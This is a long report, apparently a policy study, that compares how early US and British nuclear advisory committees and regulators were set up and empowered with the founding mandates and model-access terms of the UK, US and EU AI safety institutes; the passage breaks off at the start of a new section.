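Washington's Advisory Committee on Uranium met ten days after Roosevelt received Einstein's letter, and London's MAUD Committee met within weeks of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. By July 1941 the British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible, while the Americans were still deciding how much effort to put into studying it. Since both governments had acted quickly, speed alone cannot explain the difference. Enough memoranda, minutes and official histories survive to compare the committees in other ways.

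### Two committees on uranium

Roosevelt put three officials on his committee. Lyman Briggs, the chairman, ran the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, and the other two were ordnance officers from the Army and the Navy. They met very informally and invited scientists to join them, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the account released by the US government in August 1945. Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, all émigrés from Hungary, came to the first meeting as guests, but the report to the President went out under the three officials' names.

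The members of the British committee had laboratories, so after a meeting they could go back to Liverpool, Cambridge or Birmingham and test what they had discussed. The chairman, George Thomson, had won a Nobel prize for work on electrons, and James Chadwick had discovered the neutron. Ptak (2008), a bookseller who writes about the history of science, lists the other members as Marcus Oliphant, Patrick Blackett, Philip Moon and John Cockcroft.

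The committees also started from different questions. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the American task as looking into the state of uranium research and recommending a role for the federal government. A committee could do both conscientiously without learning whether a bomb was possible. The British had a much narrower claim to test. Frisch and Peierls (1940) wrote in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that they expected a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 to release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. Uranium-235 is the form that splits most easily, and it makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. To check the claim, the MAUD scientists had to measure how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235 and work out what it would cost to separate it from natural uranium. Chadwick's group at Liverpool took on the measurements, and Francis Simon's at Oxford studied separation.

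The Americans had a definite proposal too, but it was for a reactor. Five days after the first meeting, Szilard (1939), in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, asked Briggs to consider embedding 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide in a graphite block about four metres on each side and weighing some 100 metric tons. He admitted that nobody could forecast whether a chain reaction would start. On 1 November the committee recommended buying four tons of graphite, and then 50 tons of uranium oxide if the first experiments went well.

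Money probably doesn't explain the difference, because the British laboratories waited longer for government funds than the Americans did. The first American grant was only $6,000, which Briggs released in February 1940, half from the Army and half from the Navy, to support Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University. British universities paid for their laboratories' work until September 1940, when the Ministry of Aircraft Production signed contracts worth about £7,500, or $30,000 at the exchange rate of the time. Columbia received another $40,000 that November. Szilard later recalled that the physicists had gone to Washington for official recognition, which would have helped them raise private funds, and that the $6,000 emerged from what he called a comedy of errors.

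Both countries kept refugees out of the committees that their warnings had helped to create. Frisch was legally an enemy alien, and Peierls had only recently become a British subject. At first, officials would not tell them what the committee was doing. Peierls protested, and by the autumn of 1940 both men belonged to a technical subcommittee. Earlier secrecy rules had accidentally helped the project to start, because Frisch and Peierls, as refugees, were barred from the radar work that occupied Birmingham's other physicists and so had time for uranium.

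In America the exclusion of foreign-born scientists came later and lasted longer. In June 1940 Roosevelt moved the uranium committee into the new National Defense Research Committee under the engineer Vannevar Bush. Bush removed the military members, barred foreign-born scientists from membership and stopped physicists from publishing on uranium. Fermi and Szilard kept working at Columbia, although Army investigators advised against employing either of them on secret work. But they lost their seats at the meetings where others decided what to do with their research.

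The more damaging secrecy was inside the American government. British officials sent the MAUD Committee's minutes and reports to Briggs and heard almost nothing back. When Oliphant flew to the United States in August 1941, he found that Briggs had locked the papers in his safe without showing them to his colleagues. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some give Szilard's secrecy campaign partial credit for making physicists think about how others might use their research, while others argue that secrecy damages deliberation within governments. Briggs's handling of the MAUD papers is evidence for the second view.

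Thomson's committee reported to people who could act on its findings. The MAUD Committee's report on a uranium bomb (1941) went to the Ministry of Aircraft Production. Its members wrote that they had begun with "more scepticism than belief" but now expected about 25 pounds of uranium-235 to explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. They put the cost of a separation plant at £5 million and thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. A companion report covered uranium as a source of power. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, took the findings to Churchill, who referred the matter to the Chiefs of Staff on 30 August, adding that he was "quite content with the existing explosives".

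Briggs had reported to the White House until June 1940 and then to Bush, who also oversaw radar and anti-submarine research. By the spring of 1941 Bush wanted an outside opinion, so he asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. Compton, the physicist who led it, wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that his panel had mainly considered whether the prospects justified larger funds and "more pressure". The panel recommended six months of intensified effort. The question was again how much effort to make, and the answer could not tell Bush how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. The MAUD report gave him a figure. On 9 October 1941 he took the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to find out what a bomb would cost.

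*British Mission*, a history of Britain's part in the work at Los Alamos, also gives most weight to the aim of the research. The British pursued a bomb, while Einstein's letter led only to a basic programme on reactors. This explanation fits the documents better than money or the exclusion of refugees, since the British had less money at first and began with a similar exclusion. Having working scientists as members and a short path to the Prime Minister probably helped too. It is impossible to tell from the archives how much these advantages mattered apart from the war, because Britain expected invasion in the summer of 1940, while the United States was at peace until December 1941.

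The American committee's weakness does not count as a cost of speed. Szilard's large experiment was an available alternative, and the unread British reports were a clear later failure, but nobody seems to have found a record of Roosevelt or Briggs rejecting a better arrangement because time was short. Officials formed the committee in a hurry and then let it work slowly. According to OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office, the committee wanted to proceed only on a small scale in April 1940, despite the enthusiasm of Sachs and Szilard. The British committee did its job even though it was formed in a similar rush.

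### An agency that had to build and restrain

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on owning fissile material and the plants that made it. The Act also created a category of secret information, "restricted data", and required security checks on everyone who worked for the Atomic Energy Commission or its contractors. At first, safety was mostly an internal matter, because the Commission owned every reactor.

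The 1954 Act opened the field to private companies. It instructed the Commission, which still made nuclear weapons, both to encourage wide participation in the peaceful uses of atomic energy and to license and inspect private reactors to protect public health and safety. Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom*, a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces how the same few commissioners paid for research on a type of reactor, supplied its fuel and then decided whether a company could safely build one near a city.

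Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the powerful congressional committee that oversaw the Commission, had considered a separate regulator when they drafted the law. They decided against it because two agencies would have competed for the few engineers and physicists who understood reactors, and because the technology was so young that a separate regulator and developer might have worked against each other. They considered these problems more serious than a possible conflict of interest.

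Many people within the Commission feared too much regulation more than too little. Willard Libby, a chemist and commissioner, told colleagues in early 1955 that atomic power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Harold Price, the lawyer who organised the licensing work, proposed a single Division of Civilian Application that would issue licences and also promote civilian uses. The Commission adopted the plan, so officials had to both encourage and assess applicants, often in the same conversations.

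### Advice on the hydrogen bomb

The nine members of the General Advisory Committee could only advise, but they had considerable influence, because in 1947 only one commissioner was a scientist, while the committee included Oppenheimer, Fermi and James Conant, the president of Harvard. Historians have rated the committee more influential in its early years than the Commission itself. But physical scientists so dominated it that the Commission saw an early need for a separate committee on the life sciences, according to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Commission from 1947 to 1952. The lack of life scientists fits the first condition for a cost of speed, since biologists were available, but the Commission recognised the gap in its first year and filled it.

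In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than many Americans had expected. Some scientists and officials wanted to respond with a "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which uses the explosion of an ordinary atomic bomb to fuse hydrogen. The commissioners asked their advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it immediately. The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October without Glenn Seaborg, who was in Europe. It first heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department's counsellor and the Commission's own intelligence staff.

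In their technical advice, the members gave an imaginative and concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They warned that only a full test, not theory or small experiments, could show whether a given design would work. They thought that once the problem of igniting the fuel was solved, only the size of what could carry the bomb would limit its power. The first American device exploded in November 1952, well within the five years, though only after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a different design from the one the committee considered.

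No member supported the all-out effort. Six of the eight wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, because using it would mean slaughtering civilians on a vast scale and because they doubted that American restraint would help the Soviet Union much. They wrote that if Moscow used such a bomb, the United States could retaliate comparably with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting other nations to pledge not to develop the weapon, and expected existing instruments to detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

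The committee may have exceeded its authority in saying all this. The 1946 Act confined its advice to scientific and technical matters, and the strongest passages in the annexes are moral and diplomatic. A critic could fairly object that the members had no special competence to predict what Stalin would do. But the commissioners had asked whether to build the weapon, and the members could not answer that with physics alone. They also recommended declassifying enough about the bomb for the government to explain its policy in public. They could not publish anything themselves, so most Americans knew nothing of the argument while it could still have affected the decision.

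The commissioners divided three to two against the hydrogen bomb programme. In their memorandum to Truman, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they wrote that the problem "cannot, of course, be finally resolved within the Commission". The advisers reconsidered the question in December, and none changed position. Meanwhile the Joint Chiefs and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee, pressed for the bomb. Truman asked the Secretaries of State and Defense and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him. He met them for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950, then announced that work on the bomb would continue. In March he approved a much larger effort.

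Whether Truman was wrong is still open to argument. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged the advice basically correct in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness. That undermines the hope that this restraint would have stopped the Soviet programme, but it doesn't refute the argument that the existing American stockpile was enough to deter an attack.

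The committee's members had no protection if their advice became unpopular. This was a more serious weakness than being overruled by an elected president, who was entitled to take other advice. In 1954 the Commission held a hearing on Oppenheimer's loyalty and security clearance, and its lawyer, Roger Robb, questioned him about the 1949 report. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* records the exchange. Oppenheimer had suggested that the committee opposed only a crash programme, and Robb read him its sentence that a super bomb "should never be produced". "It opposed the program," Oppenheimer conceded. The Commission refused to restore his clearance. Later advisers could see that a written dissent might be used as evidence against them.

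Speed does not explain these limits either, since Congress took months over the 1946 Act. Congress could have included a right to publish unclassified advice, or some protection for members, but historians have not reported anyone proposing either and dropping it for lack of time. Secrecy around weapons would also have weakened a right to publish. Only the third condition is met, because the 1949 report and the 1954 hearing showed what the advisers could not do.

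### Reactor safety before the committee had any power

In June 1947 the Commission set up a separate group to advise on reactor accidents, the Reactor Safeguard Committee, with Teller as chairman. Engineers had improved cars and aircraft partly by learning from crashes, but Teller thought a reactor accident near a city could be too terrible to learn from in that way. His committee asked designers to describe the worst accident they could imagine and to show that their safety equipment would prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they found something plausible, the designers had to do more work. One engineer resigned after the first meeting, citing the pressure of other duties. He had told Teller that safeguards should rest on experience, which hardly existed yet.

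Teller recalled the committee as "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop". The commissioners valued its technical advice but considered it their own job to balance safety against the rest of their programme. In 1953 they merged it with a committee on reactor sites to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose members were part-time consultants. The earlier committee had met 20 times in the six years to 1953. The new one held seven full meetings between the spring of 1954 and April 1955, as companies began to bring in proposals. In April 1955 the Commission created a small full-time staff to assess hazards.

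The dispute that changed the committee's position began with the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of firms led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison. Cisler wanted to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, on Lake Erie, 29 miles from Detroit and 30 from Toledo. A breeder makes at least as much plutonium fuel as the uranium it uses. This reactor would be cooled by liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it meets air or water. The company planned a 100-megawatt plant. The only comparable American reactor, the experimental EBR-I in Idaho, produced at most 1.7 megawatts of electricity.

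After reviewing the preliminary plans in June 1955, the safeguards committee told the company that safety calculations needed experimental proof. That November, part of EBR-I's core melted during a test. The scientists had known the test could cause a meltdown, but a misunderstanding delayed the shutdown by a couple of seconds, and it took time to work out that bending fuel rods had probably increased the reaction. The company still applied for a construction permit in January 1956, saying it would solve the remaining problems while it built.

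On 6 June 1956 the committee wrote to the Commission's general manager that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to assure safe operation at Lagoona Beach. It wanted more experiments, including some on whether a melting core could come together and start a new chain reaction. If the experiments did not settle the matter, it suggested turning a larger planned experimental reactor into a true prototype. Harvey Brooks, who led the subcommittee on the project, estimated his own confidence in the experimental programme at about 95% and that of some colleagues at as low as 50%. He also warned that surprises in new technology often come from details that look trivial.

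The Commission did not publish the letter but could not keep it secret. On 28 June, before the Commission had decided on the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. The next day Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often disagreed with Strauss, read out the committee's conclusions to argue for more research money. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, asked for the full letter. The Commission sent it on condition that he treat it as "administratively confidential", and he returned it. The Commission refused the governor of Michigan's request for a copy, although Price had already given one to the company.

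On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a permit, with Murray against and John von Neumann absent through illness. Price's staff accepted that the known dangers were real, but thought the company and the Commission could resolve them before asking for an operating licence. Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that the Commission would not ordinarily issue a permit with so much unsettled, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". Rogers McCullough, the committee's chairman, told the meeting that the committee had not changed its view. Yet he wrote to his colleagues a week later that he did not think the Commission had gone against their advice, because it had tied the project to the experiments they wanted, so his letter does not support the claim that the commissioners simply ignored the committee.

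Three trade unions asked for a hearing at the end of August. In October the Commission released the committee's letter, conceding that its demand for confidentiality had been a mistake. Construction continued during the case. A federal appeals court declared the permit illegal in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1961, seven to two. The majority ruled that the Commission could wait to make its final safety finding until it considered an operating licence. Justice William Douglas objected that once a company had spent millions, the momentum would be in its favour.

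### How Congress changed the arrangement

Anderson's staff studied the Commission's licensing procedure over the winter. He wanted the safeguards committee's reports made public, a hearing on every power reactor and, possibly, a separate regulator. The Commission opposed all of these as general rules, though it offered to publish summaries of its own analyses. In September 1957 Congress attached amendments to the Price–Anderson Act, whose main purpose was to protect the nuclear industry from the cost of a catastrophic accident. The amendments required a hearing on every power reactor, made the safeguards committee a statutory body and required it to review every power reactor application in a public report.

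The committee still could not refuse a licence. But the Commission now had to explain itself in public if it disagreed, and Congress could consult the committee's members directly. In July 1965 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1965) replied to Chet Holifield, then the Joint Committee's chairman, that its reviews had shown no evidence for an engineer's charge that federal insurance encouraged utilities to neglect safety. The committee could therefore also use its direct access to Congress to report findings favourable to the industry.

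The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the Fermi plant again before it began operating. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1962), the committee recalled its concerns of 1955 and considered whether to let the company run the reactor at up to one megawatt of heat, a tiny fraction of full power. In October 1966, after operation had begun, a piece of metal that designers had added late as an extra safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of sodium, and some of the fuel melted. The accident injured nobody and released no significant radiation beyond the site. It was much like the surprises Brooks had written about ten years earlier, but it did not prove that the committee's specific fears about a second chain reaction were right.

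The Commission's two roles remained together until 1974. It put its regulatory staff under a separate director in 1961, but the same commissioners still oversaw both. Disputes over radioactive fallout from weapons tests had already hurt its reputation. Mazuzan and Walker credit it with publishing valuable data on fallout but say it consistently chose the most benign interpretation. Public hearings on emergency cooling systems in the early 1970s did further damage, as the Commission's own scientists disagreed with its position. The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 abolished the Commission and gave licensing, together with the safeguards committee, to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Weapons and energy research went to another agency.

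Combining promotion and regulation in one agency is the flaw in this history most likely to have come from haste. A separate regulator was an option in 1954, and Anderson suggested it again in 1956. The Fermi permit exposed the weakness soon afterwards. The evidence on whether haste caused it is mixed. Members of Congress gave a shortage of experts as a reason for the arrangement, and that shortage was partly due to haste, since a slower programme could have trained more of them. But the hurry was to create an industry, not to respond to a warning. The shortage also became a weaker explanation as the supply of nuclear engineers grew, and Congress kept the arrangement for 20 years, so for most of that time it was a choice.

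The secrecy of the committee's reports is different because the time pressure is documented. The Commission's rules allowed it to give public notice before granting a permit, and its staff had earlier described such notice as useful. But on 1 August 1956, a week before the planned groundbreaking, the staff did not put that option to the commissioners. The permit decision comes close to meeting all three conditions. The founding of the committee does not meet them, as the committee had existed for nine years by then and its private advice had caused little trouble while the government owned all the reactors.

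### What the files leave out

Outsiders can check this history only when secrecy rules allow it. Truman's advisers wrote their report on the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and the government declassified almost all of it in 1974. Minutes of a November 1954 meeting of the General Advisory Committee (1954), held a few months after Oppenheimer lost his clearance, are stamped as released "with deletions". Readers can't tell whether officials removed a bomb design or an embarrassing opinion.

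Official historians usually see more records than other researchers. Mazuzan and Walker wrote that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission placed no restrictions on their access or their conclusions, and their account of the Fermi permit is unflattering to the agency's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. Margaret Gowing's British official history, *Britain and Atomic Energy* (1964), drew on closed government files that the published edition did not cite, so few people could check her account of the MAUD Committee until the files opened.

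Much of the business was never written down. Briggs's committee met so informally that even the date of its second meeting is uncertain. Smyth gives 28 April 1940, while the Department of Energy and a memorandum that Szilard wrote that June give 27 April. Szilard's story about the $6,000 is a recollection from about 20 years later, and he had reason to present the officials as slow. In late 1956 McCullough telephoned the members of the safeguards committee to ask whether Congress should see their reports. The result of that poll survives, but the arguments apparently do not. The same is true of many private meetings in which the company and the Commission's staff settled technical questions before the formal application.

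People living near Lagoona Beach hardly appear in the licensing record before August 1956, because the Commission gave them no formal chance to object until it had issued the permit.

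## Founding documents: the mandates and access terms of the AI safety institutes

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards could not stop a reactor, but after 1957 it reviewed every commercial power reactor in the United States because companies needed a federal permit to build one. No one needs a permit to release an AI model in Britain or the United States, so the institutes there see only what developers agree to show them. The terms of that access are scattered across a speech, a policy paper, a summit statement and a handful of agreements, whereas the European Union wrote its terms into law.

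### Britain: access by promise

On 12 June 2023 Rishi Sunak told an audience at London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Early access lets a tester study a model before its public release, but priority access might mean only a better connection to one already on sale. The pledge did not specify a number of days, or whether testers could try a model without its safeguards, which they need to do to find out what it could do for someone who had broken them.

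The taskforce then had three jobs: researching safety, finding uses for AI in public services, and building up British AI capability. In the founding paper that November, the UK government gave the new institute only the safety research and left the other two jobs with the science ministry. British ministers took about six months to separate promotion from safety, which the American Atomic Energy Commission had combined for 20 years. The separation was incomplete, because ministers also expected the institute's work to encourage AI adoption, and the ministry that ran the institute was trying to attract investment from AI companies.

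The paper devotes only a few sentences to access. Ministers acknowledged that the institute's research would depend on access to frontier systems. Companies had pledged access to the taskforce, and ministers wrote that they would "seek" the same for the institute so that it could carry out "unhindered safety evaluations". AISI therefore began with only the hope that companies would extend to it a promise they had made to a different body. Ministers also said they were working on ways for companies to respond to the institute's findings, including by acting on risks that governments identified. Three years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still found nothing that obliged a company to act.

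The paper also outlines a stronger arrangement, which it presents as something to develop later. Among its "additional approaches", ministers suggested that the institute might support a clear process for AI companies to disclose information about their systems to bodies responsible for public safety, where regulators did not already provide one. They noted that several of these ideas had parallels in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety.

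The institute could also choose what to publish. techUK (2024), the trade association for British technology companies, told its members that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could train a model to pass its tests, and would publish selected results without proprietary or security-sensitive information. This is a reasonable way to protect a test, but an outsider who reads a reassuring summary cannot tell what the institute left out.

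At a session at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, a group of governments and companies made the British arrangement international. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before but took no part in the session. Sunak's statement as chair recorded a shared view that governments should help test the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. This was a real change of position for the companies, which until then had been the only judges of whether their models were safe. But the statement imposed no legal duty, set no minimum testing period and named nobody to settle disputes.

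Later memoranda with individual companies made the promises more detailed, but none is legally binding. The government signed one with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI that July. Both covered using AI in public services and attracting investment as well as security research. In December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to a more technical partnership with AISI that covered sharing proprietary models and data and studying how to monitor a model's written reasoning. The first two agreements combine the government's roles as customer, host for investment and examiner, and officials who want a data centre from a company may be slow to publicise a disagreement with it about testing.

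### What the change from safety to security removed

Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that "security" better fitted a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In his statement to Parliament (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)), he added that the team's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech" or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. Other parts of his department would handle those issues.

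Kyle described these as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That seems inconsistent with the founding paper, in which ministers made societal impacts one of four areas for early evaluations. Under that heading they listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects and damage to democracy. They also gave tools for finding bias in training data as an example of the institute's research. The meaning of "security" had changed too. In 2023 ministers defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, and put misuse, accidents and social harm under "safety". In 2025 "security" covered threats to the country and crimes against its citizens. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, notes that people still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are, so either word leaves officials some latitude.

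In practice, the change removed less than the statement implied. Institute researchers later led a large study of how chatbots shift political opinions, which *Science* published in December 2025. Kyle still raised loss of control, citing the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. He also added a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and promised to test models from any country, "open or closed". The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which is broad enough to cover most of what the founding paper listed.

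If the institute drops a subject, there may be no other body to take it up. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described a patchwork in which many regulators deal with some of the harms and "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". The committee was most worried about discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected instead to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that frontier models bring their own cyber vulnerabilities into the defence systems that use them. An institute that shares the military's interest in using the models might find it hard to raise that problem.

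This narrowing came 15 months after the founding and from a different government, so haste did not cause it. It was easy to do because the mandate had been issued in 2023 as a policy paper, which a minister could revise with a speech and a written statement, without a vote in Parliament.

### The American centre and the duty that disappeared

In Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, President Biden told NIST to write guidelines for testing powerful models, including by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. To complement the guidelines, he told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies. A company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, more than any model publicly known at the time had used, had to disclose its training plans, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that make it work), how it protected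 them, and the results of its red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which anyone who wilfully refuses to provide information can face a fine or prison. NIST's guidelines were voluntary, but a company would have had to tell the government how its model performed when tested under them. The order did not mention an AI safety institute. The Commerce Department announced one within NIST two days later, on its own authority, so the institute wrote the tests and the department held the power to require reports.

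In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. President Trump revoked the order on his first day, 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. The institute survived because it had never depended on the order. Congress gave presidents the power to demand information in 1950 and has not taken it away, but each president decides whether to use it on AI developers. Under this report's definitions, the reporting duty was binding but not a statutory power, because a president could end it alone.

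This is closer to a drawback of speed than anything in the British papers. Biden said when he signed the order that Congress still needed to act, so he knew legislation was the alternative, and the order gave the government in days what a bill would have taken months or years to provide. But no bill was close to passing. He used an order mainly because Congress was unlikely to agree on a law, and he would have faced the same Congress if he had moved more slowly.

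With the reporting duty gone, the centre's access rests on agreements. On 29 August 2024 NIST announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute receive major new models before and after their public release, study them with the companies and suggest safety improvements. NIST did not publish the texts, so outsiders do not know how much notice the companies must give or whether either side can withdraw. Under these terms, the institute ran two joint tests with its British counterpart. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 and published their report on 19 November. Their report on OpenAI's o1 appeared 13 days after the model's release. The companies received the results in time to act on them, but customers could read them only after the models were released.

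The 2025 renaming changed the centre's mandate more than its access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the centre to be industry's main point of contact for testing, make voluntary agreements, evaluate foreign rivals' systems, including for hidden malicious behaviour, and guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. That last duty will make it awkward for the centre to support another country's regulator. The direction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" also dates from 2025 and outlived the second renaming. The second renaming probably followed from a September 2026 executive order in which Trump told every department to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The new name could easily mislead people into thinking that the centre deals only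 with AI more capable than humans.

Control of the centre can also shift without a change to its documents. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that Lutnick had invited the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director to manage it jointly with him, and that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House to work under them.

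Some members of Congress want to make the centre harder to dissolve. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law until at least 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, which Obernolte called insufficient. He offered amendments to raise the amount to $100 million and to lift a cap on expert staff, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. The bill would also give the centre its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

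The measures Roll Call described would protect the centre's existence and budget but would not give it the right to demand a model. Congress did much the same for the General Advisory Committee in 1946. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a wider draft that would combine the centre's legal status with safety provisions for frontier models and override many state AI laws. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

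### Europe: an office first, powers later

The European Commission created its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, about seven weeks after negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act and before the Act was law. The decision gave the office, which is part of the Commission's directorate for digital policy, the job of developing ways to evaluate general-purpose models, watching for unforeseen risks and preparing to enforce the Act. The power to compel companies came 921 days after the decision, but the Commission could start hiring and drafting while the Act took effect in stages.

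Since August 2025, the Act has imposed duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the companies are based. For models already on sale by then, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. It must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

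Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce those duties step by step. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, after consulting a board of member states. The company must then give access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the company to fix it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Companies that refuse access, mislead officials or ignore an order face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They can challenge these fines before the EU's Court of Justice.

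The AI Office does not approve models before release, so the Act is not a licensing system like the one for American reactors. An exemption for research partly determines how far the Act covers testing inside a laboratory. Most of the big developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, under which they give the office a report on a model's risks and safeguards, normally before the model goes on sale. Meta refused to sign. Unlike the British and American pledges, the code is backed by law, and a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The office's powers are four months old, and it is too early to know how well they work against a company that resists.

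| | AISI | The US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' policy paper of November 2023; no statute | Commerce Department decision of November 2023; no statute | Commission decision of January 2024; powers from the AI Act |
| Who may be tested | Developers that agree; anyone whose model is public | Developers that agree; anyone whose model is public | Any company with a general-purpose model on the EU market |
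| When | Before release by consent; afterwards at any time | Before release by consent; afterwards at any time | When documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| With what access | Whatever the developer grants | Whatever the unpublished agreements allow | Documents, then the model itself, including source code |
| What it may publish | Selected results, without proprietary or sensitive material | No public rule; joint reports in 2024 | A list of models with systemic risk; trade secrets stay protected |
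| After a bad result | Advice to the developer and ministers | Suggestions to the developer | Orders to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall; fines |

Either of the institutes that rely on voluntary access can download an open-weight model, one whose weights its developer has published, and test it without asking the developer. Consent therefore matters most for closed models before release. But testing an open-weight model after release comes too late to do much about any problems found, because nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

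### Why other countries copied the weak version

When Britain launched AISI, the American Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that the two countries' institutes would work "in lockstep", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In April 2024 she and her British counterpart signed an agreement to test models together and exchange staff. Japan followed the two countries in February 2024, opening an institute within a government information technology agency. Singapore gave the role to an existing university research centre that May. By the end of the year, South Korea had placed an institute in a state-funded electronics laboratory and Canada had announced its own.

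These bodies have so little power partly because of where governments housed them. A standards agency or research laboratory can hire scientists and start testing without new legislation, so ministers could have an institute in time for the next summit, but such a host has no inspectors and no authority to punish anyone. Ministers also had less to gain from compulsory powers than Washington or Brussels did, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. If Canada or Singapore gave OpenAI an order, the company might simply delay a product's local launch, while a request might get them a place in a joint test.

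Deliberate policy mattered as well. Many of the governments wanted AI investment, and a research institute let them take the danger seriously without alarming investors. South Korea has since gone further than most. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for the institute but gives the power to investigate companies to the science minister. British critics of AISI's position now want roughly the same division of labour.

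In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network, whose first members included Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Late in 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name, which became "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". For an early joint exercise, they chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that none of them needed permission to test. Comparing methods is useful because two laboratories can get different results from the same model by asking it questions in different ways. But membership gives no right to see an unreleased model that another member is testing.

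The EU AI Office is the only founding member of the network that can fine a developer. Under the AI Act, the Commission may share confidential information with other countries' "regulatory authorities" if it has a confidentiality agreement with them. AISI has said since its launch that it is not a regulator, so on a strict reading it might not qualify. The EU's compulsory powers may therefore do little to give more information to institutes that rely on voluntary access.

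### Attempts to repair the British arrangement

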